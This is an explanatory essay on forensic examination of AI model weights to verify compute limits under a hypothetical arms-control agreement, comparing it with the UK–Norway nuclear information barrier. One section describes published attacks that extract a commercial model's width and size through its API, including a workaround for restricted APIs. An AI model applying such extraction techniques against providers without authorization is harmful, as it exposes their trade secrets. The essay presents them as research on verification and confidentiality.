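# Information Barriers and Limited Reporting of AI Model Forensics

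## Model forensics and the problem of reporting its results

Model forensics is the study of a finished AI model to find out how much computation and what data its maker used, what procedure they followed, and whether the model descends from an earlier one. It could matter for arms control, because if states ever agree to limit or declare the training of very powerful AI systems, someone will have to check that they comply, and a finished model may be among the best evidence. But an examination thorough enough to show whether a maker broke a rule will also reveal things that the maker has good reason to hide. Limited reporting addresses this problem by allowing as thorough an examination as necessary but releasing only a short answer, in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand. One precedent is the device that the United Kingdom and Norway built to verify the dismantlement of nuclear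 warheads, which measures radiation and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail.

### Weights, architecture and training compute

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights little by little as the model processes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The weights stay fixed when training ends, and anyone who has a copy of them and the code to run them has the model. The architecture determines how the weights combine, including the number of layers, their width, and which weights are used for each token.

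That last point matters because many recent models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. A "mixture of experts" layer holds many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a released model with 31.7 billion parameters. In each of 23 layers, the router picks six of 128 experts, and one further expert is always on, so about 3.3 billion parameters are active for any one token (3.75 billion with the input embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers). The amount of computation depends on the smaller figure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active per token. It needs as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter model but only as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter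 one.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The usual approximation is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters active per token and D the number of tokens the model processed in training, repeats included. The 6 comes from counting. For each token, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards costs about twice as much again, so 2 + 4. The formula ignores some of the work, such as comparing tokens with one another across a long text, and nobody should read it to three decimal places.

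For example, the model in *EMO* (2026) has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens and then another 50 billion. Its training compute is therefore 6 × 10^9 × 1.05 × 10^12, or about 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP. An examiner who put all 14 billion parameters into the formula would get 8.8 × 10^22, fourteen times too much. To get N right, the examiner needs to know not just the file size but also the architecture, specifically how many experts there are and how many the router picks.

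PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes guidelines in which the European Commission favors training compute as a measure because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one figure that companies can estimate fairly easily. An inspection that reports only this figure does not directly reveal either quantity, but a rival who already knows the model's size can work out the amount of data by division.

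The two factors also differ greatly in how hard they are to determine. Someone with the weights and the architecture can count N, but the file doesn't contain D, so an examiner would have to infer it from whatever traces training leaves in the weights. Research on such traces has begun, mostly with small models and on different questions. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, recovered the proportions of different sources in a fine-tuned model's training data by comparing its weights with those of the model it started from. Their average error was as low as 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 (roughly 5 and 10 percentage points), both small models from 2018 and 2019. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses the weights to select, from a large body of text, substitute data good enough to train a model of similar performance. Both methods concern the content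 of the training data, and neither measures how much computation the maker used. The scenario that follows assumes that examiners can measure this, with some margin of error.

### An undeclared training run

Suppose a group of states has agreed to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP, and a model turns up that matches none of the declarations. One member suspects a breach, and the parties agree to an examination to establish whether an undeclared run above the threshold produced the model. A model with 400 billion active parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens. The *EMO* model was trained with about 1/16,000 of the threshold compute.

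The figure of 10^26 is invented for the example, but it falls within the range of real proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification, and the compute limits in them range from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP. European Union law already has a similar duty to declare. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, according to the law firm note *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* (Paul, Weiss), and the European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that companies must notify the Commission when they develop such a model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes an international version in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model,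 and firms that rent out computing power would check for the notification before letting them start.

Most proposals plan to monitor computers. The policies that Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate include on-site inspectors, chip registries, satellite images and re-running declared workloads, but no category in their tables covers examining finished weights. Their analysis nevertheless suggests a use for it. They divide enforcement into three tasks, and finding hidden data centres is the first to become unworkable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They report that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, which is roughly 10,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip that the field uses as a standard unit of compute), and might miss smaller ones. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a run gets 40 percent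 of that, 10,000 of them reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. A violator near the limit of satellite detection could therefore cross the scenario's threshold in under a year, and the model might be the first evidence of the violation that anyone else finds.

Four parties have a stake in the examination. The examined state is the one whose model the examiners study. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call it the "prover", a term from computer security, and point out that it may be a private institution or a government that binds the companies on its territory. The inspecting state, which they call the "verifier", needs evidence that the examined state complied. A secretariat, the permanent staff of an international body, may carry out the inspection on behalf of all members. The obvious precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which,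 as Baker and colleagues note, checks compliance with nuclear agreements and refers apparent breaches to states for action, mainly through the UN Security Council.

The fourth party is commercial competitors, in the inspecting state or elsewhere. They have no role in the agreement, but what government inspectors learn can reach them. A cautious examined state will assume that its competitors may learn whatever the inspecting state learns.

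### Too much and too little

The first option is for the examiners to hand over the weights, the architecture, the analysis and its result. The inspecting state could then repeat the work and would have little left to doubt. The examined state would very likely refuse, because the weights are the product and the rest of the file would show a rival how to build a better one more cheaply. Suspicion of theft is already high. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a commentary from about the start of December 2026, finds it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. He may be wrong, but a government that shares his suspicion will not agree to hand over its weights.

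Secrecy can extend to single numbers. OpenAI published its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, despite the figure's competitive sensitivity, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Such concerns predate AI. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in good part because inspectors might have learned the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms. They treat this as an example of a general tradeoff between transparency and security, but they allow that a check that demonstrates compliance and reveals nothing else may avoid the tradeoff altogether.

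At the other extreme, a report could consist of the single word "compliant". The problem then falls on the inspecting state, which can't tell from the report whether the equipment worked, the examined state rigged it, or the file inside was a smaller model substituted for the real one. Harack and colleagues think planners should expect this kind of cheating. They assume that states will try to demonstrate their compliance while also looking for ways around the checks, and will cheat wherever they can get away with it.

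Even with fully trustworthy equipment, a forensic result cannot establish that no undeclared run took place. Harack and colleagues stress that negative claims like this are much harder to establish than positive ones: a state can give a credible account of what one team did and still be unable to show that no other team exists. A forensic result covers only one file, so if it clears that file, the inspecting state learns something about that model but nothing about models it has never seen.

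*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the same two demands, for enough evidence of compliance and for the protection of commercial and national security secrets. One of its examples of a claim worth verifying is that total training compute did not exceed a threshold, which is almost exactly the question in the scenario. The answer could be short, but it is difficult to make a short answer believable.

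### The vocabulary of limited answers

Most of the terms for this come from nuclear inspection, and the last comes from cryptography.

| Term | Meaning | Example in the scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information barrier | Equipment and procedures that take in sensitive measurements and release only an agreed, non-sensitive answer | A sealed computer reads the weights, runs the analysis and lights a green or a red lamp |
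| Attribute | An agreed property that the inspected item must have | "Training compute of 10^26 FLOP or less" |
| Pass/fail result | An answer that says only whether the barrier confirmed the attribute | The green lamp |
| Bounded claim | A statement that a quantity lies above, below or between stated limits, with a stated confidence | "Between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, with 95 percent confidence" |
| Authentication | The inspecting state's check that the equipment reports truthfully | Its engineers feed the computer a test model of known compute and see whether the right lamp lights |
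| Certification | The examined state's check that the equipment leaks nothing beyond the agreed answer | Its engineers make sure that the computer has no radio and keeps nothing in memory |
| Commitment | A cryptographic fingerprint (hash) that fixes a file's contents without showing them | The examined state hands over a 64-character string computed from the weights; a different file would give a different string |

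Authentication and certification are easy to confuse because both are inspections of the same machine, but they address opposite fears. Authentication is for the inspecting state, which fears that the lamp will give a false result and would like to open the machine after it has handled the real weights. Certification is for the examined state, which fears that opening the machine at that point would expose the weights.

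A commitment lets the inspecting state confirm that the file in the machine is the one the examined state committed to earlier, but no fingerprint can show whether that was the right file.

Commercial chips already offer something close to an information barrier, called confidential computing. As the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes it, a developer and an evaluator would agree on code that both can review. The developer would privately supply the model, the evaluator would privately supply the test, and each would learn only the final result. The board adds that this confidentiality is probably not secure against every state-level attacker, which is a problem here because the attackers of concern are states.

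### Proposals without a treaty

As of early December 2026, no treaty uses any such system for AI, and the work is still at the stage of research and proposals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from one of the main machine learning conferences, describes AI verification as a research agenda that has only recently emerged, and says that the need and political will for treaties might arise. Many of the technologies that Baker and colleagues survey have yet to be built or stress-tested. The experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed widely about verification hardware that would be useful between states. The optimists estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought it impossible. New proposals are still appearing. In November, Martin and Kelly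 (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on frontier AI can take a form that allows verification, reporting and independent audit.

Governments have taken a small step in another direction. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November. According to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, the plans Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described include comparing how the two sides test advanced models before release, keeping humans in control of the technology, and warning each other of serious incidents, but not inspecting each other's models.

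The next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, produced an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent announced it on television, but no written statement from the talks contains it, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the American broadcaster Voice of America. According to the same report, Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. About a week later, Wiblin still treats an AI treaty with China as something Washington might one day want.

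The channel for incident warnings is about the most modest form of reporting two rivals could set up, and it raises the same difficulty. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in October that the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, and that how long it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information (*US, China plan AI incident channel*).

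## What an examination of a model reveals about its maker

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's architecture or size, the hardware, the training compute, the dataset or the training method. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) quotes the passage that says so and gives the usual reasons for such secrecy, which are that models are expensive to train in a competitive market and that attackers do better when they know more about their target. The omitted details are a good list of what an inspection could expose. An examiner can read some of them straight from the weight file but has to infer the others, in some cases very roughly.

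### What the file contains

A weight file is a set of labelled tables of numbers, and most of a model's architecture can be worked out from the number and size of the tables. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model is a convenient example because OpenAI also described its architecture, in *Introducing gpt-oss* and in the model card, *gpt-oss*. The article *gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open weights models since GPT-2* gives the numeric format.

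| Feature | How an examiner finds it | gpt-oss-120b | What a competitor gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | Count the repeated blocks | 36 | The depth, which affects how quickly the model responds |
| Tokenizer vocabulary | Count the rows of the embedding table | 201,088 tokens | A link to other models with the same tokenizer |
| Experts | Count the expert blocks in a layer | 128, of which 4 are active per token | The balance between what the model can store and what each token costs |
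| Attention design | Compare the sizes of the tables that relate tokens to one another | Grouped, with a group size of 8 | A way to save memory on long texts |
| Numeric format | Check how many bits each number takes up | 4.25 bits per parameter in the expert layers | A way to serve the model on fewer chips |

The model's width, the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token, equals the length of a row in the embedding table. These readings are essentially exact, except for the number of active experts. A router could pick four or eight experts from the same 128, and only the settings supplied with the weights specify how many. A state that wanted to understate N could supply false settings, but the model would probably perform worse with them, so the examiner could check the settings by testing the model's performance.

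Small details about how a model is built can be worth a lot of money. At 16 bits per parameter, the 117 billion parameters of gpt-oss-120b would take up 234 gigabytes and need at least three chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. In its released format, the model fits on one. A competitor that had failed to compress its own model this far would learn from the format alone that it is possible.

### Training tokens and compute

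*ScAn-Bench* (2026) gives a version of the compute formula that shows how close the file brings an examiner to the answer:

C = 6T[L(4d² + 2Sd + 3dh) + dV]

L is the number of layers, d the width, h the width of the larger block inside each layer, and V the vocabulary size. The examiner can read all four from the file. S, the length of the training texts, matters little unless they are very long. That leaves only T, the number of training tokens (D in the simpler formula).

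Nobody appears to have published a validated method that recovers a large model's token count or training compute from its weights alone. The best evidence is that researchers estimating compute for models with downloadable weights still relied on the makers' own statements, which an inspection is supposed to avoid. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) combines each model's structure with training details from model cards, repositories and papers. *Limite 1B* (2026) takes its comparison figures from public reports and warns that they count different stages of training for different models. For the Qwen3.5 models, it assumes the 36 trillion tokens reported for their predecessor, Qwen3.

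Older work has inferred training history from weights, but only for tiny networks. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) used about 16,000 training runs of image networks, most of them with between 20,000 and 390,000 weights. *Hyper-Representations* (2021) predicted training settings and test accuracy from the weights of small networks. According to *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026), this line of work can also predict the epoch, or how many times a network has gone through its training data, which comes close to a token count. But these methods learn from large populations of similar networks with known histories. The scenario's model has 400 billion active parameters, a million times as many as the largest of those image networks, and no one will train thousands of models that size to calibrate a test.

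Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, suggests a different approach. About 936 entries in the gpt-oss vocabulary have rows with unusually small values, probably because those tokens never occurred in training. Many training procedures shrink every weight slightly at each step (weight decay), and a row for a token that never occurs does nothing but shrink. If each step multiplies the row by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, then its length falls from r₀ to r after about

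n = ln(r₀/r) / (ηλ)

steps. With η = 10^-4 and λ = 0.1, for instance, a row that has shrunk to 37 percent of its original length has gone through about 100,000 steps, and multiplying by the number of tokens per step gives T. The difficulty is that the examiner would need to know the original length, the learning rate (which usually changes during training), the decay and the tokens per step. The file contains none of these, and a factor-of-two error in any of the last three becomes a factor-of-two error in T. A commenter on Finke's post adds that the reasoning assumes a particular kind of decay and separate tables for input and output. A maker with something to hide could also just overwrite the rows, since the model hardly ever uses them.

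Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. In this stage the model writes many answers to each prompt and learns from the ones that score well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N operations per token to write the answers, 2N for a reference model to evaluate them and 6N to learn from them. The total is 10N, or 8N without the reference model. The number of tokens is the number of prompts times the answers per prompt times their average length. If the scenario's model had trained without a reference model on 10 million prompts, with 16 answers of 10,000 tokens each, this stage would have used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5 percent of the 10^26 threshold. With 100 million prompts it would have used half the threshold. *Limite 1B* leaves reinforcement learning out of the figure for its model, so an agreement would have to state whether its limit includes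 this stage.

The main alternative is to count operations during training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a processor beside each AI chip that attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result, so that an auditor could trace the receipts back to the random starting weights and add up the operations. The equipment must be in place before the run begins, so this method would not work for a run that the state hid. In the scenario, the most plausible procedure is probably to demand training records from the examined state and test whether the weights are consistent with them. The resulting estimate would still have a margin of error, which determines how far above the limit the estimate must be to raise an alarm.

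### Traces of the training data

Makers guard the choice and mixture of their training data among their closest secrets. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss mentions just a text-only dataset of "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Finke learned somewhat more by examining the weights. Among English tokens, those with the largest values in the embedding table are often words typical of code and step-by-step reasoning. He suggests that reinforcement learning on coding may have come last in training, but acknowledges that such tokens might just receive unusually large updates.

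Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites were also among the tokens with large values. Finke asked several OpenAI models to translate 50 Chinese tokens and name the language, asking four times for each token. A model receives a token as a bare number, so if it can translate the token, the token almost certainly appeared in its training data. GPT-5 recognized some of the phrases but not others, and Finke concludes that its training data included phrases from adult websites. Tokens the models recognized also tended to have more search hits on the code-sharing site GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.448), which he treats as weak evidence that part of the training data came from there.

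I find the recognition test more convincing than the inferences from the size of the embeddings, because, as a commenter objects, that size reflects many factors. But it matters more for inspections that GPT-5 is a closed model. Finke could study it this way because it shares a tokenizer with gpt-oss, so releasing the weights of gpt-oss exposed something about GPT-5.

Other methods recover the kind of data used in training rather than particular phrases. The method in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* finds substitute training data, but it needs the weights from both before and after fine-tuning. On a news classification task, the substitute data brought a model to 80 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for randomly chosen data and 88 percent for the expert benchmark. Such a substitute would be useful to a competitor, but an inspector couldn't use it to prove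 that the maker had trained on a particular file.

Two studies of Microsoft's small Phi-3 models show how uncertain inferences about a model's training can be. Both found a disruption in the early layers that appears only with English text. *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (2025) says it is consistent with a training emphasis on English, but cautions that the tokenizer, the mix of subjects or the architecture could produce similar patterns. *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) calls what looks like the same pattern a "synthetic scar" and attributes it to training on synthetic data, partly because it recurs in Phi-3.5. But the recurrence doesn't establish that cause, because the two versions may well share other features besides their data.

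### Descent and distillation

The evidence is much stronger on whether one model descends from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether two models began from separate random weights. Shuffling the units inside a layer consistently doesn't change how a model behaves, so their order is arbitrary. Two separately trained models have unrelated orders, while a fine-tuned model keeps its ancestor's order. The test compares the first model with the second and with many shuffled copies of the second. If the unshuffled version matches best by a wide margin, the two models almost certainly share an ancestor.

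The test produces a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this closely. Zhu and colleagues tested 210 pairs drawn from 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. A faster version of the test gave p-values below 10^-300 for related pairs. It worked even for a model that had trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent of its ancestor's training budget. To check for false alarms, they trained two near-identical models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four points. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, well within what chance would produce.

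A cheater can easily defeat this version by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first matches up the units of the two models. Its values were near zero for every related pair and spread out as expected for the 141 unrelated pairs. They stayed very small when individual layers were retrained from scratch. However, the test has no mathematical guarantee, and Zhu and colleagues describe their simulated adversary as only somewhat strong.

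In the scenario, the examined state might claim that the suspicious model is merely a fine-tuned version of one it had declared. The test could check this if both sets of weights were available. Cruder methods can sort models into families with fewer resources. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses a simple sum over each layer's weights, and Zhang and Prasad (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, use a statistical profile that survives later training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests that don't need the suspect's weights, but they are resource-intensive and need part of the record of the order in which the original model was trained on its data. The paper predicts that some developers will be reluctant to disclose this.

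Distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", requires other methods. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent because it did not inherit the teacher's weights, but it does inherit writing habits. In early 2025, *Who Taught You That?* (2025) identified teachers at well above the chance rate of 20 percent, but reported considerable room for improvement. By July 2026, *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reported near-perfect accuracy in controlled experiments, provided that the examiner also has the student as it was before distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) used only the models' current outputs and picked the documented teacher for every descendant of DeepSeek-R1 distillations that it tested. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) attributed two students of GPT to the right family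 even though they had different base models.

Methods for identifying a distilled model's teacher choose from a list of candidates, so they could mislead if the true teacher isn't on it. A competitor would care about the result because it might support a claim that the maker had copied the competitor's model. The inspecting state would care because a distilled model can benefit from its teacher's training compute without that compute appearing in its own total.

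### What outsiders can already find out

How much a report gives away depends on what rivals know without it. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could learn the width of commercial models only by querying them through their APIs, the interfaces that customers' software uses. A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. The lists of scores can therefore vary in at most as many independent directions as the width, whatever the prompts. Carlini and colleagues collected scores for many prompts and counted these directions, getting 2,047 for an open model with a width of 2,048.

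With OpenAI's permission, the researchers then tried the attack on five of its models. They recovered widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 1,536 for three older models, at $1 or $2 each, and published them because OpenAI had retired those models. The attack also worked on two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that those widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish them, and they agreed. This was a small, voluntary case of limited reporting, since readers learned that the measurements were correct but not the widths themselves.

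OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now give a probability only for the token the model produces and no longer let users adjust the scores, which blocks the 2024 attack. Ellis and colleagues get around these restrictions with prompts that mix scripts and symbols, which lead the model to produce a very wide range of tokens. They sample until the same set of tokens has appeared under many prompts, estimate the model's width from the probabilities, and use response times to estimate its depth and parameter count.

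On 32 open models, whose true dimensions could be checked, the attack's estimates of width were off by 23 percent on average and exactly right for four models. For models above 3 billion parameters, its estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53 percent. The attack needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, which would cost over $200,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. So the restrictions have made the attack less accurate and far more expensive, but a government or a large company could easily afford it.

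Two other methods estimate a model's size from the text of its responses alone. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asks models about obscure facts, because storing such facts takes parameters. Calibrated on 93 open models, the estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.5, with a 90 percent interval of about a factor of three either way. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) derives minimum sizes from how well models continue famous texts. For mixture-of-experts models, Li's estimate tracks total parameters better than active ones. The compute formula requires active parameters, so a rival would have to combine the estimate with other clues such as price and speed.

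### How harmless figures combine

Now suppose that a secretariat publishes an exact compute figure of C = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for a model whose active parameters a rival knows to be N = 4 × 10^11. Then

D = C / 6N = 3.1 × 10^26 / (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^14

so the maker trained on about 130 trillion tokens, or some 320 per active parameter. The rival now knows how the maker divided its budget between a larger model and more data. Even a rival who knows N only to within a factor of three can place D between about 43 and 390 trillion.

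A competitor can also use the same figure to compare the maker's efficiency with its own, because the model's benchmark scores are public. If the competitor needed 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP to reach similar scores, it learns that the maker's methods are about twice as efficient and that it is worth spending money to find out why. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 215 million H100-hours. Assuming also that an H100-hour costs $2, the maker's training run costs about $430 million and the competitor's costs twice that.

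The advantage is temporary because everyone's methods improve. Li cites an estimate, called the Densing Law, that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months, so a factor of two would be a lead of 3.5 months. I would treat this as a fast estimate, because the example given with it, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, implies a doubling only about every 11 months. The estimate also counts parameters rather than training compute, and a small model may match a large one because its maker trained it on far more tokens. Li finds no significant gain over time in the factual knowledge a model holds per parameter. A secret that gives a factor of two might therefore provide a lead of anywhere from a few months to a year, and longer for skills that depend on stored facts.

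A government may care more about that lead than about the money. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists among the risks of cooperation that it could help a rival catch up or expose sensitive information about a strategic technology. Its example is a device that prevents unauthorized nuclear detonation. The United States was able to share the basic design with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets. As the arithmetic shows, a rival can combine an exact compute figure with public information to learn much more, even though the figure alone looks as harmless as that basic design.

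### Open and closed weights

If a maker has released its model's weights, anyone can download them and repeat the examination. Finke published a repository for reproducing his analysis of gpt-oss, and a competitor could read the number of layers and experts in minutes. Reducing the inspectors' report to a pass or a fail would protect very little, and it would prevent other states from checking the inspectors' work. Anything the examiners learned from the maker's own records, such as the token count or the list of data sources, would still need protection. An inspection of an open model may well depend on such records, since compute can't yet be recovered from weights alone.

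An examination can reveal much more about a model if its weights are closed. An outsider who queries a closed model might estimate its width to within a quarter and its size to within a factor of two or three. An examiner with the file learns both exactly, along with the expert layout, the attention design and the numeric format, and could keep a copy of the model. Some cryptographic proofs keep the weights secret but reveal the architecture, so hiding the weights alone is not enough to protect all this information. The maker should also consider which of its models are already public, because an open model that shares a tokenizer or training data with a closed one can help outsiders learn about the closed one. The undeclared model in the scenario would most likely be closed, since a state that had broken the agreement would have little reason to publish the evidence.

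## The UK–Norway information barrier for nuclear warheads

When a nuclear-armed state dismantles a warhead, inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons are not allowed to look at the warhead they are supposed to verify, both for national security and because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty forbids the recognized nuclear-weapon states from helping anyone else acquire nuclear weapons and forbids the other members from accepting that help, so an inspector who learned the warhead's design could put both governments in breach.

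A detailed gamma-ray measurement taken from outside a sealed container can confirm that there is plutonium inside, but an expert could also use it to work out the plutonium's exact composition, something about its shape, and what surrounds it. The United Kingdom and Norway therefore set out to build an information barrier.

The collaboration grew out of an offer Britain made at the NPT's 2005 review conference. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the two countries' working paper for the next review conference, a technical exchange began in late 2006 between Norway's radiation protection authority, the British defence ministry and VERTIC, a non-governmental organization that studies verification. In early 2007 they brought in three more Norwegian institutions and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's warheads. Work on a joint information barrier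 began that year. No nuclear-weapon state had attempted this kind of research with a non-nuclear state before.

A Norwegian study group had reviewed Britain's earlier work and noticed that almost the only people discussing information barriers were government scientists in nuclear-armed states, who had published little. Other countries might therefore distrust a barrier even if it worked perfectly, which gave Norway a practical reason to take part.

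*Presentation on the UK-Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues, 2009) lists the engineers' starting assumptions. They expected that the two sides would trust only a device they had developed together, and that complex computing would be hard to authenticate. Even if they managed to authenticate the device, they expected to struggle to prove this to the non-technical officials who had to make the decision. They concluded that they should keep everything as simple as possible.

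### From gamma rays to a colored light

The first component is a germanium detector, which stands outside the container. When a gamma ray deposits its energy in the germanium crystal, the crystal produces an electrical pulse proportional to that energy. An electronic unit measures the pulses and counts how many fall at each energy to produce a spectrum. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own fixed energies, so plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 appear as two sets of narrow peaks. The peaks sit on a broad background from scattered gamma rays and other sources nearby.

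The software fits a curve to the relevant peaks, subtracts the background and calculates the area A under each peak, which is the number of gamma rays of that energy that the detector caught. In outline, the ratio of the two isotopes is then

N₂₃₉ / N₂₄₀ = (A₂₃₉ / A₂₄₀) × (k₂₄₀ / k₂₃₉)

where N is the number of atoms of an isotope and k the number of gamma rays that the detector should catch per atom. Physics supplies most of k. Plutonium-240 has a half-life of about 6,560 years, compared with 24,100 years for plutonium-239, so an atom of it is about 3.7 times as likely to decay in any given hour. Published tables give the share of decays that produce a gamma ray of a particular energy. The rest of k depends on the container and the position of the detector, but these affect both isotopes in much the same way if the peaks lie close together, so they largely cancel.

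The ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 distinguishes plutonium made for weapons from other plutonium. Weapons-grade material is typically about 5 or 6 percent plutonium-240, which gives a ratio between 15 and 20 to one, while plutonium from used power-reactor fuel usually has a ratio of two or three to one.

The last step is to compare the ratio with a threshold that both sides have agreed on. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a second working paper, describes a barrier that tests only whether the ratio exceeds the threshold, because a state may regard the exact composition of its plutonium as secret. With a threshold of ten to one, for example, plutonium at 12 to one or 20 to one would produce a green light, and reactor plutonium would produce a red one. In the design described in 2010, the unit shows the inspectors nothing else and deletes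 all the data as soon as it displays the result.

Inspectors learn very little from a red light. In the 2010 version, it could mean that the declared material was absent or that there was too little of it, and a poor measurement could presumably trigger it too. The inspectors would have to repeat the measurement or ask the host state for an explanation.

### Parts and software that both sides can check

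AWE built one prototype from the joint design, and two Norwegian institutions, the Institute for Energy Technology and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, built another. Norway and the United Kingdom considered joint design essential because the only output is a colored light. Someone who sees only a green light has to trust every step that led to it, because they cannot examine the spectrum, where a scientist would often notice a problem.

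The barrier is portable, runs on batteries, and is built from standard electronic parts that anyone can buy. These choices kept the cost down and made inspection easier, since an engineer can compare a commercial part with other examples of the same part. The unit is also modular. Before a measurement, the inspectors can ask the host to swap any module for another, and can then examine the modules for alterations. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that processed the data, which is the one a cheating host would have most reason to tamper with. The same problem is worse for computers that process a model's weights.

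The two countries also wrote the software twice. One version is in Ada, a high-level programming language popular for safety-critical systems. People can read Ada fairly easily, and mathematical tools can prove some properties of a program written in it. But the processor can't run Ada directly, so a compiler must first translate it into binary code. The compiler is itself a large and complicated program, and a compromised one could insert something that isn't in the text the inspectors read.

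The other version is in assembly code, which spells out the processor's instructions almost one by one. It is tedious to read, but the program that turns it into binary does very little, so an engineer could check the binary against the text by hand. Norway and the United Kingdom wrote both versions to perform the same mathematical analysis and to find out whether one would be easier to authenticate, though their 2015 paper does not identify either as easier.

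### Tests with cobalt and plutonium

The first prototypes tested for cobalt-60, a common radioactive isotope unrelated to warhead design. Detecting it posed many of the same technical problems as detecting plutonium, but the two teams could work together without handling secrets. In June 2009 they used both prototypes in an exercise in Norway, in which inspectors followed a mock bomb containing cobalt through a mock dismantlement. Mykkeltveit (2012), in *Semiannual Technical Summary*, records that the inspectors used the barrier system four times and that it correctly confirmed the material each time.

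This was a useful demonstration, but it provides almost no evidence of reliability. A device that gives four correct passes in a row could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 53 percent (at 95 percent confidence, since 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 consecutive correct passes. Because the declared material was present every time, the four measurements also could not show whether the device would miss a violation.

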